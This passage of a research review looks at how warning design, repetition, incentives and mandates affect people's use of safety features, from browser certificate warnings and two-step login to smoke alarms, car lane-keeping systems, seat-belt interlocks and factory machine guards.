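| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

Adherence rose by 27 points, only about one of which came from the text. Yellow worked less well than grey, although the researchers had expected it to work better because safety standards associate it with caution. The experiment tested the button, the hidden link and the other visual changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

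Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. Adherence among ordinary users who shared their data rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% around the end of the year. This is a before-and-after comparison, but it agrees closely with the randomised result, and it covers millions of warnings, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The persistence is less impressive because most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so a typical user had seen the new design only a few times after four months.

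So people obeyed the new warning much more often while understanding it little better. They were mostly following the browser's recommendation, so their safety depended on its accuracy. The logs didn't record which warnings were caused by real attacks. Suppose that one in a hundred was. Per thousand warnings, the new design would then have stopped about three more attacks and turned people away from about 270 more harmless pages. That could still be worthwhile if an attack does serious damage and most of the pages don't matter much. But users who can't tell attacks from false alarms can't judge that tradeoff for themselves, and the same visual tricks would work just as well for a feature that mainly benefits its maker.

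Some users may have turned back only because they couldn't work out how to get past the warning. Felt and colleagues saw no complaints about this in Chrome's help forum, but that is weak evidence against it, since a person who believes a page is unreachable may just give up or open another browser. In an earlier laboratory study of Firefox's warning, some participants had asked to do that.

Three years later, adherence had improved, but *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) still listed comprehension among the unsolved problems.

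### Asking less often

Warning design explained only part of the gap between Chrome and Firefox. Another possible explanation was that Firefox stored overrides, while Chrome discarded them when the browser restarted.

Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), randomly varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to override a security warning. They ran the experiment for three months so that even the longest periods could expire, then recorded 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. They also measured what they called regret, which was how often people who had overridden a warning turned back when they saw it again after the override expired.

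| How long Chrome remembered an override | Adherence rate | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until restart | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

The effect is nearly as large as that of the complete redesign, but it doesn't mean that people became more careful. Removing 20 of every 100 warnings, all repeats that people would have overridden anyway, is enough to raise adherence from 56% to 70%. The real gain is fewer pointless interruptions, which Weinberger and Felt hoped would make users trust the remaining warnings more.

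Someone who overrides a warning during a real attack stays exposed until the override expires, so remembering overrides for longer makes a mistake more harmful. The researchers accepted an increase in regret of up to five points, which made one week the best choice. They also had Chrome forget an override as soon as it received a valid certificate from the same site. A person who ignores a warning on a café's compromised network and later visits the site from home will therefore see the warning again the next time they visit the site from the café.

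Google adopted the one-week rule in September 2015, and adherence among ordinary users reached 72%. Firefox's rate in the 2013 logs was 67%, which falls between Chrome's rates when it stored users' choices for the shortest period and for one week. Much of the difference between the browsers that design couldn't explain therefore probably came from counting repeat visits, and Firefox users may never have been much more cautious than Chrome users.

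Few people knew the rule existed. Months after the change, 60% of Americans surveyed said they didn't know how long Chrome would remember their decision, and half wanted Chrome to remember it only while they were using the site.

### Getting used to warnings

A quick click can come from habituation or from a decision the user made on an earlier visit, and researchers can't distinguish the two from logs alone. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), measured attention directly. They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days while showing them images of software, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied in colour, symbol or animation.

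Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings were repeated. Participants fixated on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that varied. However, people don't see 160 warnings a day in ordinary life, and they may look at a warning without obeying it.

The team's second experiment measured how well students obeyed instructions to reject risky apps. For three working weeks, students downloaded and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions that the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had passed a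 quiz on these four. The analysis covers the 102 of 134 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw about five permission warnings a day.

At the start, both groups of students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warning kept changing rejected 76%. Changing the warning's appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

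The students probably hadn't forgotten the rule, because they still rated the risky permissions as very worrying afterwards. They might have concluded from experience that risky apps did no harm, but both groups had the same experience, so the 21-point difference between them must come from how the warnings looked.

Novelty is hard to keep up, though. The researchers prepared 16 versions and introduced four new ones every four working days, enough for 16 days. The experiment ended after 15 days, so it can't show what happens once people have seen every version many times.

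Software makers don't control everything that users get used to. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, including ones that people had never seen. This can happen even to someone who knows the difference between them. The effect was weaker when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different action.

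Users may ignore warnings even from a browser that rarely shows them, because other programs interrupt them all day. Herley similarly complains that security advisers overuse a shared supply of user effort, but here most of the programs competing for attention have nothing to do with security. Designers therefore have a reason to make security warnings look different, even though everything in a program is usually supposed to look alike.

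### Forcing people to look

Another approach blocks the risky choice until the user has had to notice the important information. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested this on people they had paid a dollar to review online games. One of the game sites belonged to the researchers and seemed to require a Microsoft plug-in. A dialog named the plug-in's publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". The misspelling was a sign that the software might be malicious. The 2,277 people who reached the dialog saw one of 12 designs.

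With an ordinary dialog, 61% installed the plug-in from the fake publisher and 63% from the real one, so the name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name first, 32% installed the fake and 60% the real one. A highlight that moved to the name, combined with a five-second wait, worked about as well. Comparing the two publishers matters because a dialog that was merely tiresome would put people off both. The delays began only when someone moved the mouse towards the install button, and cancelling was always immediate.

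Paying attention didn't protect everyone. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 could later pick the name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. This is the kind of risk compensation Peltzman described in drivers, although a stated reason is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour.

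A second experiment, with 573 people, used a request for file access. Its results were in the same direction, but most could have been due to chance. Doubling the wait from five to ten seconds increased refusals of harmless and dangerous requests by about the same amount, so the longer delay added friction without helping people choose.

The third experiment tested habituation. Participants spent five minutes dismissing the same dialog as often as they could. Then a line of text that had been irrelevant told them to choose the other button. Only 14% of those with the ordinary dialog responded the first time, and 61% never did. A yellow highlight had worked well on newcomers in the first experiment, but here it raised the figure only to 15%. Among designs that delayed people, between 43% and 73% responded immediately, and retyping had the highest rate.

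A follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), added groups that had seen the dialog only a few times. When the dialog had no special design, the share of people who noticed the change fell to a third with heavy repetition. Repetition had no such effect on the two designs that made people interact with the changing text.

The designs that remain most effective after repetition are also among the slowest, with retyping the slowest of all, which is a problem for features that users can switch off. In the model of one user and one setting, the more burdensome each interruption is, the sooner the user turns the feature off. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected retyping to be quite annoying and suggested it only where a mistake would be especially serious. If a frequent request, such as an AI coding agent's permission prompt, required retyping, users would probably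 click "don't ask again" within a day.

### What laboratories get wrong

Vance and colleagues describe two earlier laboratory studies that linked repetition to carelessness. In 2008, Egelman and colleagues found that people who recognised a warning were more likely to disregard it. In a 2012 study by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those blamed the warnings they saw every day. Unlike the experiments that varied repetition at random, these studies cannot establish cause. People who recognise a warning may also have more computing experience, and people asked to justify a risky click may give a reason that sounds respectable instead of the real one.

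The experimental setting also changes behaviour. Schechter and colleagues gave participants an online banking task with increasingly alarming signs that the site was unsafe. Two-thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one-third of those using their own passwords, apparently because the role-players had nothing of their own to lose.

Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated an earlier laboratory test of certificate warnings and asked participants about their choices. Felt and colleagues report that 40% of these participants said the laboratory had influenced them, while Akhawe and Felt give 46%. The true influence could be larger or smaller, since people aren't always aware of what affects them.

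Taking part in a study can also make people more careful. Vance and colleagues' students had studied the list of risky permissions and heard that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Ordinary phone users have no such list, so they would probably reject the same apps far less often than the students' 87%. The comparison between changing and unchanging warnings is more trustworthy than the rates, because both groups had the same instructions.

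Weinberger and Felt add that laboratories fix the number of times each person sees a warning, while in real browsing a few people see the same warning over and over. This alone may explain a difference between click-through rates in a laboratory and in a browser.

### Beyond the first few months

The Chrome redesign is strong evidence for making the safe choice easy and the override harder to find, at least when a warning does both. The evidence that fewer false alarms keep people attentive is less direct. It comes mainly from experiments in which people dismissed artificial dialogs for only minutes. Adherence also rose when Chrome remembered users' decisions for longer, but that increase may only reflect how the rate is calculated.

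None of the experiments lasted a year. Google had good reason to stop early, since it didn't want to keep showing people a warning it believed was less safe. For this reason, Felt and colleagues chose not to test the rejected designs on ordinary users, and Weinberger and Felt could keep measuring the one-week rule but not the alternatives. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether a later change in adherence comes from the design or from changes in the web.

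Like the 2013 logs, the experiments don't count people who later switched warnings off or left the browser, so making warnings harder to override could raise adherence while lowering retention. Google could detect this only by leaving a small random group on the old design for a year or more and counting how many people in each group still used Chrome with its warnings on.

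## Payments, discounts and automatic enrolment

The browser experiments varied how a warning looked and how often it appeared. Other researchers and companies have changed users' incentives by paying them, offering discounts and game items, or withholding a service from anyone unprotected.

### The price of running an unknown program

Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, paid people to download and run an unexplained program, which security experts advise against. In September 2010 they posted a job on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, offering workers the chance to "get paid to do nothing". Workers had to let the program run for an hour. It was harmless, but they had no way of knowing that. The researchers raised the payment each week for five weeks, and nobody could be paid twice.

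| Payment | Viewed the job | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Ran it, out of those who viewed the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% |

About a fifth of the people who looked at the job ran the program for one cent, and more than two-fifths ran it for a dollar. Half of the downloads requested administrator access, which triggered a permission prompt on Windows Vista and Windows 7, but the prompt had no measurable effect on how many people ran the program. In a follow-up survey of 513 people who had run it, about 70% understood that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous.

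Many of the workers who ran the program for a dollar may have concluded that it was probably safe, which it was. They had clicked through a consent form for a research study, and people on worker forums vouched for the job because the researchers paid on time and antivirus programs didn't flag the file. The result therefore doesn't show that workers would accept a known infection for a dollar.

The rise from 22% to 43% is also hard to interpret, because the better-paid job attracted different people. The share of survey respondents from developed countries rose from 9% to 23%. People who ran the program for 50 cents or more rated such downloads as more dangerous than people who ran it for less. Christin and colleagues conclude that higher pay persuaded cautious people who would have ignored the lower offers.

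Malware that takes over a computer to attack others is usually designed not to disturb the computer's owner. Much of the harm therefore falls on other people, and a worker who accepts a dollar may be acting reasonably in their own interest.

### Choosing protection at known odds

Herley argues that users who reject security advice are behaving rationally. This is difficult to test in real life because hardly anyone knows the risks. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) built a simulated bank account for *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* in which they could state the risks exactly.

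They invited 150 Mechanical Turk workers to use the account for five days and keep whatever was left in it, up to $5. Some started with $1 and earned another dollar for each day they logged in. Others started with $5 and had to log in daily to keep it. A script "hacked" accounts at random and emptied them. At the start, each person could turn on two-step login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Each person also learned their risk of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and the share of hacks that two-step login would prevent (50% or 90%).

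Redmiles and colleagues considered it rational to turn on two-step login if the expected benefit exceeded the value of the time spent logging in. The expected benefit was 2.5 cents in the lowest-risk group (1% × 50% × $5) and $2.25 in the highest-risk group (50% × 90% × $5). They valued participants' time at $4.97 an hour, so the average of 142 seconds spent logging in during the first round was worth about 20 cents. Turning on two-step login was therefore never rational in the lowest-risk group and always rational in the highest.

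| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Turned on two-step login | 51% | 56% |
| Chose rationally, everyone | 48% | 58% |
| Chose rationally, lowest risk | 33% | 46% |
| Chose rationally, highest risk | 63% | 75% |

In the first round, 48% of choices were rational, about what tossing a coin would produce, so the result is no evidence that people calculated. In that round, 67% of the lowest-risk group turned the feature on, slightly more than the 63% in the highest-risk group. But in the researchers' statistical model of all the groups, people facing a higher risk were more likely to turn it on, so the stated odds probably had some influence. In the second round, both groups moved in the right direction, with use falling to 54% in the lowest-risk group and rising to 75% in the highest-risk group. People seem to have learned something from trying the feature, although only 107 of them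 completed both rounds.

A person's first choice was the best predictor of their second. The odds of choosing two-step login in the second round were 83 times as high for people who had chosen it in the first. Everyone had to create a new account and decide again, so the effort of changing a setting can't explain this. Redmiles and colleagues attribute it to anchoring, a tendency to stick with one's first decision, but some people may like the feature more than others.

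People were also more likely to turn on two-step login to protect money they already had than money they had yet to earn. The odds were 2.3 times as high for those who started with $5. A company might therefore persuade more users with a benefit they already have and would otherwise lose than with one they could gain.

Redmiles and colleagues also estimated the value of two-step login for 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, using risks they describe as fairly arbitrary. If everyone used it, it would take $275 worth of time and prevent $148 of losses. If only those who stood to gain used it, it would take $32 worth of time and prevent $128 of losses. On these numbers, a company would do better to enrol the people most at risk than to push everyone equally.

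### Prompts on Facebook

Two-step login, also called two-factor or multi-factor authentication, has usually been opt-in, and few people opted in. Google introduced it in 2011, but in 2018 a Google engineer told a conference that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it (The Washington Times, 2018). At Dropbox, a file storage service, the share was below 1% in 2016.

In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested ways to increase adoption of two-step login without paying users. They randomly assigned US Facebook users who didn't have it to different prompts with a "Turn On" button. The experiments averaged about 622,000 participants.

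A headline about increasing protection against hacking raised the odds of a click by 33% compared with a neutral one. Explaining that Facebook would ask for a code at logins from unfamiliar devices raised them by 28%. A promise that setup took only a few minutes had no noticeable effect, nor did the headline "Your security is our responsibility". In further experiments, adding the user's first name raised the click rate by 26%, covering the whole news feed raised it by 22%, and adding a grey "Not Now" button raised it by 11%.

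These are relative gains on a very low base. According to the researchers' model, about 1% of users clicked the neutral prompt, so a gain of a third is about three more users per thousand. Even if the effects of all five improvements multiplied together, roughly 97% of users would still not click.

Of the people who turned on two-step login after a prompt, 95.2% still had it on after 90 days, about 8% more than among people who had turned it on without one. Golla and colleagues suggest that prompting may improve retention as well as adoption. But they didn't randomise this comparison, and the two groups may have had different reasons for starting. It probably helped both groups that Facebook asks for a code only when it doesn't recognise the device.

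### Google's automatic enrolment

In 2018, Google was reluctant to make two-step login compulsory because it feared driving users away. In 2021, it began switching the feature on for some people who had not asked for it. According to AMU's *150 Million Google Users To Get 7 Days' Notice*, Google selected people who regularly signed in, used its products on a phone and had given it a recovery phone number and email address, so they were unlikely to be locked out. Google told them a week in advance, and they could opt out.

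By February 2022, Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step login and had required it for another 2 million who published videos on YouTube. In *Making you safer with 2SV*, Kim (2022) announced that account compromises had fallen by 50% "among those users".

9to5Google (2022) reported this figure as a comparison with people who were not enrolled, but in Dark Reading's *Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change*, Kim explained that it was the improvement users saw after they adopted two-step login, and that it "isn't a one-to-one comparison". She added that the first people enrolled might have been more security-conscious than others, in which case later groups would benefit more.

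A before-and-after comparison also reflects any change in how often criminals attacked these accounts over the same months. Two-step login very likely prevented many break-ins, since a stolen password alone no longer opened the account, but the number is uncertain without a similar group that Google did not enrol. Google could easily have created one by enrolling a random half of the eligible accounts first.

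Kim's announcement gives the number of people enrolled but not how many opted out or later switched the feature off. The closest substitute is from November 2024, when *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud* (Upadhyay, 2024) reported that 70% of Google users had multi-factor authentication. Automatic enrolment probably accounts for much of the increase from under 10% in 2018. But the 70% isn't a retention rate, and it may include people whose employers require two-step login.

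Google has also made it easier to turn two-step login back on. When a user switched it off, Google used to delete their registered phone, backup codes and other second steps, so they had to set everything up again to return. Since a change announced by Google (2024), it keeps these second steps.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Workplace figures are similar to Google's. *Authentication in 2026*, by the Okta executive McDermid, reports 70% adoption in the latest data from Okta, which sells login software to employers. Many of these people have no choice because their employer decides. SC Media's *Phishing-resistant authentication is taking off* reports that password use among workers in Okta's data fell only slightly, from 95% to 93%, in the year to January 2025.

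Passkeys change the effort of signing in more than a reward would. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or screen lock, so the safer method can also be quicker. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% said they had enabled a passkey on at least one account.

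That share can't be compared directly with Google's 70%, because someone with a passkey on one account and only passwords on thirty others counts as an adopter in the survey. The same problem affects older figures. According to Dark Reading, 28% of people in the United States used two-factor authentication in 2017, when it protected fewer than one in ten Google accounts.

### Discounts and dances

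Video game companies have experimented most with rewards for two-step login. *Get a Free Item Pack with Every Activation!* (Busse, Amft and colleagues, 2019) describes several. *Fortnite* gave players a dance for their character, and *World of Warcraft* gave them room to carry more items. Players usually lost the reward if they switched two-step login off. Robinson mentions discounts outside games, from the email marketing company Mailchimp and the web host NIC.UA.

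Busse and colleagues asked game studios for figures on the adoption of two-step login from before and after they introduced a reward for it. None replied, so the researchers surveyed 462 gamers in early 2018 instead. Among respondents who used each service, 84% had two-step login for *Guild Wars 2*, 76% for the game company Blizzard and 71% for the game store Steam, all of which offered an incentive. The figures were 48% for Facebook and 13% for Reddit.

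This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the incentives. The researchers recruited many participants from online forums about these games, where the most enthusiastic players gather. A game account can also hold hundreds of hours of progress and items that thieves can sell, so its owner has more reason to protect it than a Reddit account.

Asked what motivated them to use two-step login, 88% of players named security, 22% cosmetic rewards and 5% advantages in the game. But when Busse and colleagues described hypothetical offers, 39% said they would very likely turn on two-step login for a cosmetic reward and 51% for an advantage. As with risky clicks, people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Rewards could also work as advertising, since a player who sees someone else's new dance may ask how to get it and learn about account security.

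Rewards can also make people suspicious. In group interviews with 15 young Germans, some feared that a company offering something in return for a phone number planned to sell it. They liked a permanent 5% shop discount much better when the second login step used an email address the shop already had. One participant objected that poorer households would depend on the discount and so have no real choice.

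A visible reward can put people without the safety feature at risk. If only players with protected accounts can perform a dance, a thief can focus on those who never do. Busse and colleagues therefore recommend rewards that do not reveal which accounts are unprotected.

Published results probably make incentives seem more effective than they are, because companies can announce successful programmes without mentioning failed ones. Of the company programmes described here, only Facebook's prompts had a randomised comparison group, and the prompts offered no reward.

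### When the reward ends

A one-time reward should affect retention differently from a continuing benefit. In October 2019, the game company EA offered a free month of its subscription service to players who turned on two-step login (Nair, 2019). Once the month was over, the offer gave players no reason to keep the setting on.

In the model of one user and one setting, a single gift is enough at 200 interruptions a year, because inertia keeps the feature on afterwards. At 300 interruptions, the user loses $22 over two years by keeping the feature on. That is more than the effort of switching it off, valued at $15, so the user switches it off however large the gift was. A discount of $4 a year, which the user would lose by switching the feature off, would cut the two-year loss to $14 and keep the feature on, but only while the discount lasted.

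One-off rewards should therefore work best for features that rarely interrupt users, such as two-step login that remembers their devices. Facebook's 95.2% retention without any reward suggests that most people who accept this feature will leave it on for at least a few months. But a reward might attract less committed users, who might switch it off sooner. A company could measure this by withdrawing the reward from a random group and counting how many switch the feature off.

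Compulsion at work is a rough parallel. After Carnegie Mellon University made two-step login mandatory for its employees, researchers found that some people had also started using it on other accounts where it was optional. The researchers can't say from their surveys how common this was, but the finding suggests that people who have to use a feature sometimes come to find it worthwhile.

### From reward to requirement

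Some companies withhold part or all of a service from users without two-step login. The game examples below come from Busse and colleagues and describe the rules in 2019.

| Service | What a user without two-step login goes without |
|---|---|
| *Fortnite* | A dance |
| *World of Warcraft* | Extra room for items |
| Steam | Fast trades with other players, which otherwise take up to 15 days |
| *FIFA Ultimate Team* | The online and mobile versions of the game |
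| YouTube, for 2 million creators | Access to their own channels |
| Google Cloud | Access to the control console |

None of these companies physically stops anyone from switching the feature off, since a user can always give up the service. Whether an incentive amounts to enforcement depends on how much the user would lose. A *Fortnite* player without the dance still has the whole game, while a creator who earns a living from YouTube has no practical choice. The same rule can be decisive for one person and trivial for another, as Steam's delay is for a player who never trades.

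Several companies have moved from encouraging safety features to requiring them. Google began reminding its cloud customers about two-step login in November 2024 and planned to require it from early 2025 for everyone who signed in with a password. CRN's *MFA Mandatory For Google Cloud, Android And Workspace Users In 2025* reports that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had introduced similar rules earlier in 2024. Facebook requires extra protection only for the people attackers are most likely to target. According to a later update to *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries* (Gleicher, 2021), these users have 14 days to enrol, after which Facebook asks them to do so when they log in. More than 9 million had enrolled by May 2022.

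Requirements also apply to people for whom the feature works badly. *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, an analysis of tens of millions of records from two universities with mandatory two-step login, found that users abandoned or failed more than one in twenty attempts. Golla and colleagues cite its estimate that the average user spends tens of minutes a year on the second step, and a survey at Brigham Young University in which half the respondents had been locked out of their accounts at least once. People with a choice might have switched the feature off after being locked out.

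A condition is also less effective when compliance is poorly checked. Cyber insurers often ask businesses whether they use two-step login, and a business that answers falsely can lose its cover. That is a strong incentive, but the insurer may not discover a false answer until after an attack, and a business that protects only some of its accounts may still answer yes.

Software can check more often whether a safety feature is on. Riot Games' shooter *Valorant* requires players on Windows 11 to have Secure Boot on. This feature blocks unapproved software while the computer starts up, which makes some kinds of cheating harder and stops some malware. Players who give up the game will probably leave Secure Boot on because it rarely interrupts anyone.

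Many banking apps will not run on a phone whose owner has removed the manufacturer's built-in restrictions. The app can check for this each time the owner opens it, so access depends on the phone's current state. But some owners install tools that hide the changes so they can keep both the app and the modified phone. The phone then passes the check without the protection that the check is meant to guarantee.

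## Inspecting the device and asking its owner

Researchers can inspect a device themselves instead of relying on an app, which depends on what the phone's own software reports, or on usage logs, which cover only people who agree to share data. When a driver brings a car in for service, for example, an inspector can note which safety systems are on without any effort from the driver. But an inspection shows only the settings at that moment. To learn why the owner left them that way, researchers have to compare different designs or ask the owner.

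### Smoke alarms

Anyone can silence a battery-powered smoke alarm by taking out the battery. Of the two common types, ionisation alarms respond more readily to the small particles from flaming fires, and photoelectric alarms to the larger particles from smouldering ones. Cooking also gives off small particles, so ionisation alarms tend to go off more often when there is no fire.

In a randomised trial published in 2008, Mueller and colleagues installed ionisation or photoelectric smoke alarms in 761 households in King County, Washington, and checked them after 9 and 15 months. At the first check, 20% of the ionisation alarms and 5% of the photoelectric ones were not working, and the difference persisted at 15 months. In both groups the most common reason was a missing or disconnected battery.

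Because the researchers assigned the types at random, the difference must come from the alarms. False alarms are the most plausible cause, although the trial didn't vary them separately from the other differences between the two types.

Ionisation alarms are more annoying but have one advantage. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, an article about a project in Cape Town, describes tests in full-size shacks in which they reacted slightly faster than photoelectric alarms to flaming fires, though photoelectric alarms reacted fastest to smouldering ones.

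A heat detector, which does not sense smoke, did not respond to smouldering fires and went off too late for people to escape flaming ones. But an alarm also needs its battery to work. In the trial, 95% of photoelectric alarms and 80% of ionisation alarms were still working after nine months. At those rates, photoelectric alarms would give slightly more warnings overall even if they detected only 85% of the fires that ionisation alarms could detect (95% × 85% is 81%, against 80%).

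### Cars brought in for service

Many cars can warn the driver of a likely collision ahead or of drifting out of the lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, has sent inspectors to dealers' service centres to see whether drivers leave these systems on. IIHS's *lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an early count of Honda cars, in which only a third had the lane warning on but all except one had the collision warning on.

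The same people owned both systems, so a general dislike of safety technology can't explain the difference. Lane warnings go off much more often in normal driving, partly because many drivers change lanes without signalling. They also prevent less harm. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) cites estimates that lane warnings reduce the relevant crashes by 3% to 11%, and that collision warnings with automatic braking reduce front-to-rear crashes by up to half. In the model of one user and one setting, lane warnings have a higher n and probably a lower b.

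Cox and colleagues organised a larger count of 2,384 cars at ten dealers around Washington, DC, between August and October 2023. They included only systems that stay off once the driver switches them off.

| Maker | Cars | Lane system on | Main type of alert besides a visual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | Vibration or sound, as the driver prefers |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | Vibration |
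| Ford | 325 | 78% | Vibration |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | Vibration, then sound |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | Sound |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | Sound |

The lane system was on in 87% of the cars, compared with 51% in a similar count in 2016. Some of this increase comes from the choice of cars. The inspectors spent longer at Mazda and Volvo dealers, and these two makers account for 60% of the 2023 sample. If each of the six makers counted equally, the figure would be 77%. Use probably still rose, since Ford, Honda and Volvo all improved on their earlier rates, and Mazda was already at the top.

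The two makers that relied on sound had the lowest rates. Other features of their cars could explain this, but in the 2016 count, drivers were also 16% more likely to leave vibrating alerts on than audible ones. In a separate field test that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. A vibration takes as long as a beep and carries the same information, so makers seem to have reduced the annoyance with little loss of safety.

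Newer systems can also steer or brake gently to keep the car in its lane. By 2023, 99% of the cars could do this, up from 44% in 2016, and their drivers were 54% more likely to have the system on than drivers of cars that could only warn. That estimate is rough because only 22 cars in the 2023 count were in the warning-only group, but the 2016 count also found a difference, of 35%. Earlier research by the same group found that drivers were more likely to keep a system on if it stepped in sooner and prevented more drifts. People apparently tolerate interruptions more when they can see the system working.

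The effort of switching off also mattered. The lane system was on in 93% of cars where the driver had to use a settings menu and in 81% of cars with a button. After allowing for the maker and other differences, Cox and colleagues estimated the menu's advantage at 15%. But almost every Mazda driver left the system on with either design. This fits the model, in which the effort of switching off affects only people who would rather have the feature off.

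Mazdas with a menu setting for the system also have a button that turns it off for one trip. The inspectors recorded the menu setting, so they would have counted a driver who presses the button every morning as someone who keeps the system on. Even so, a driver who presses the button in a moment of annoyance loses protection only until they next start the car.

Only 293 of the cars let drivers turn automatic braking off permanently, and 93% of those had it on. Most of the makers' newer cars either have no such switch or turn the braking back on at every start. A third of the 293 were Ford F-150 pickup trucks, and 14% of these had the system off. Ford allows this because owners may fit a snowplough or other equipment to the front bumper, so some of them had a good reason to turn it off.

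The count is weak evidence of how long drivers keep these systems on. The lane system was 2% less likely to be on for every additional 10,000 miles a car had covered, which might mean that drivers slowly lose patience with it. But it was also 2% more likely to be on for every additional year of the car's age. Inspectors would have to check the same cars more than once to measure retention.

### The seat-belt interlock

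The United States once required a much stricter design, under a rule introduced in 1973 that kept new cars from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars* cites a study in which 48% of drivers of 1974 cars with this interlock wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 7% of drivers of 1973 cars with only a buzzer.

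Jalopnik adds that 52% of drivers seem to have defeated the interlock, but this figure appears to be the share who weren't wearing belts. That is a poor measure of tampering, because a driver could fasten the belt to start the car and then take it off, and someone who had disconnected the interlock might still wear a belt out of habit.

Many drivers did tamper with the interlock. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, owners of some cars could unplug it. Even owners who didn't dislike belts had a reason to do so, because the sensor in the passenger seat could register a bag of groceries as an unbelted person and stop the car from starting. There was a bypass button for such faults, but it sometimes failed too.

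This false alarm was unusually disruptive because a mistaken interlock could leave a driver stranded, whereas a mistaken browser warning only keeps someone from one page. After many complaints about interlocks, Congress in 1974 barred the regulator from requiring them and let owners and dealers remove them. The same law also ended the requirement for continuous reminders, although these were milder. The National Academies reported in 2004 that the regulator still couldn't require such technology.

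Belt use in the affected cars fell once the interlock was no longer compulsory. A later government survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, found that 29.2% of drivers of 1974 models wore belts, down from 48% in an earlier survey. The size of the drop is approximate because the surveys were different, but the interlock clearly hadn't led most of its users to wear belts by choice. The later survey also found that 24.2% of drivers of 1975 models and 21.1% of drivers of 1976 models wore belts. The government attributed the higher rates in the older cars to interlocks, some of which were presumably still connected.

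A reminder can raise belt use about as much as an interlock, at least for a while. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study of rental cars from before the interlock rule. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no system and significantly more often in cars with a buzzer or an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not significant. This seems to conflict with the 7% for private cars with buzzers. One likely explanation is that owners had time to disconnect the buzzer or get used to it, while renters soon returned the car.

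More recent research also favours reminders. IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* describes a study in which 49 people who wore belts only some of the time drove two cars for a week each, with different reminders or an interlock that limited the car's speed. IIHS combined the results with an earlier study and concluded that a sufficiently persistent reminder could match an interlock. It estimated that putting such a reminder in every US vehicle could save nearly 1,500 lives a year. A week is too short to show whether drivers would stop noticing the sound or find a way to disable it, and all 49 had recently received a ticket for not wearing a belt.

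### Machine guards

Factory workers disable safety features for reasons mostly unrelated to sound or inattention. A machine may have a door that stops it when opened, a fixed fence, or a light barrier that detects a hand. Workers can bypass a door switch by fitting a spare part that makes the machine register the door as closed.

According to the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), accident investigators in Germany suspected that workers often defeated machine guards, but official accident statistics had no code for it. Researchers therefore had to ask people. The first study, HVBG's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), used one questionnaire about how often workers defeated guards and another about why. It suggested that workers had bypassed more than a third of the guards on metalworking machines.

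DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that guards were permanently defeated on 10% of machines and temporarily defeated on another 17.2%. The combined estimate was 39.6% in wood and metal companies and 22.4% in the chemical industry. These figures are respondents' estimates rather than inspection results, and the average weights each respondent equally, regardless of how many machines they supervise.

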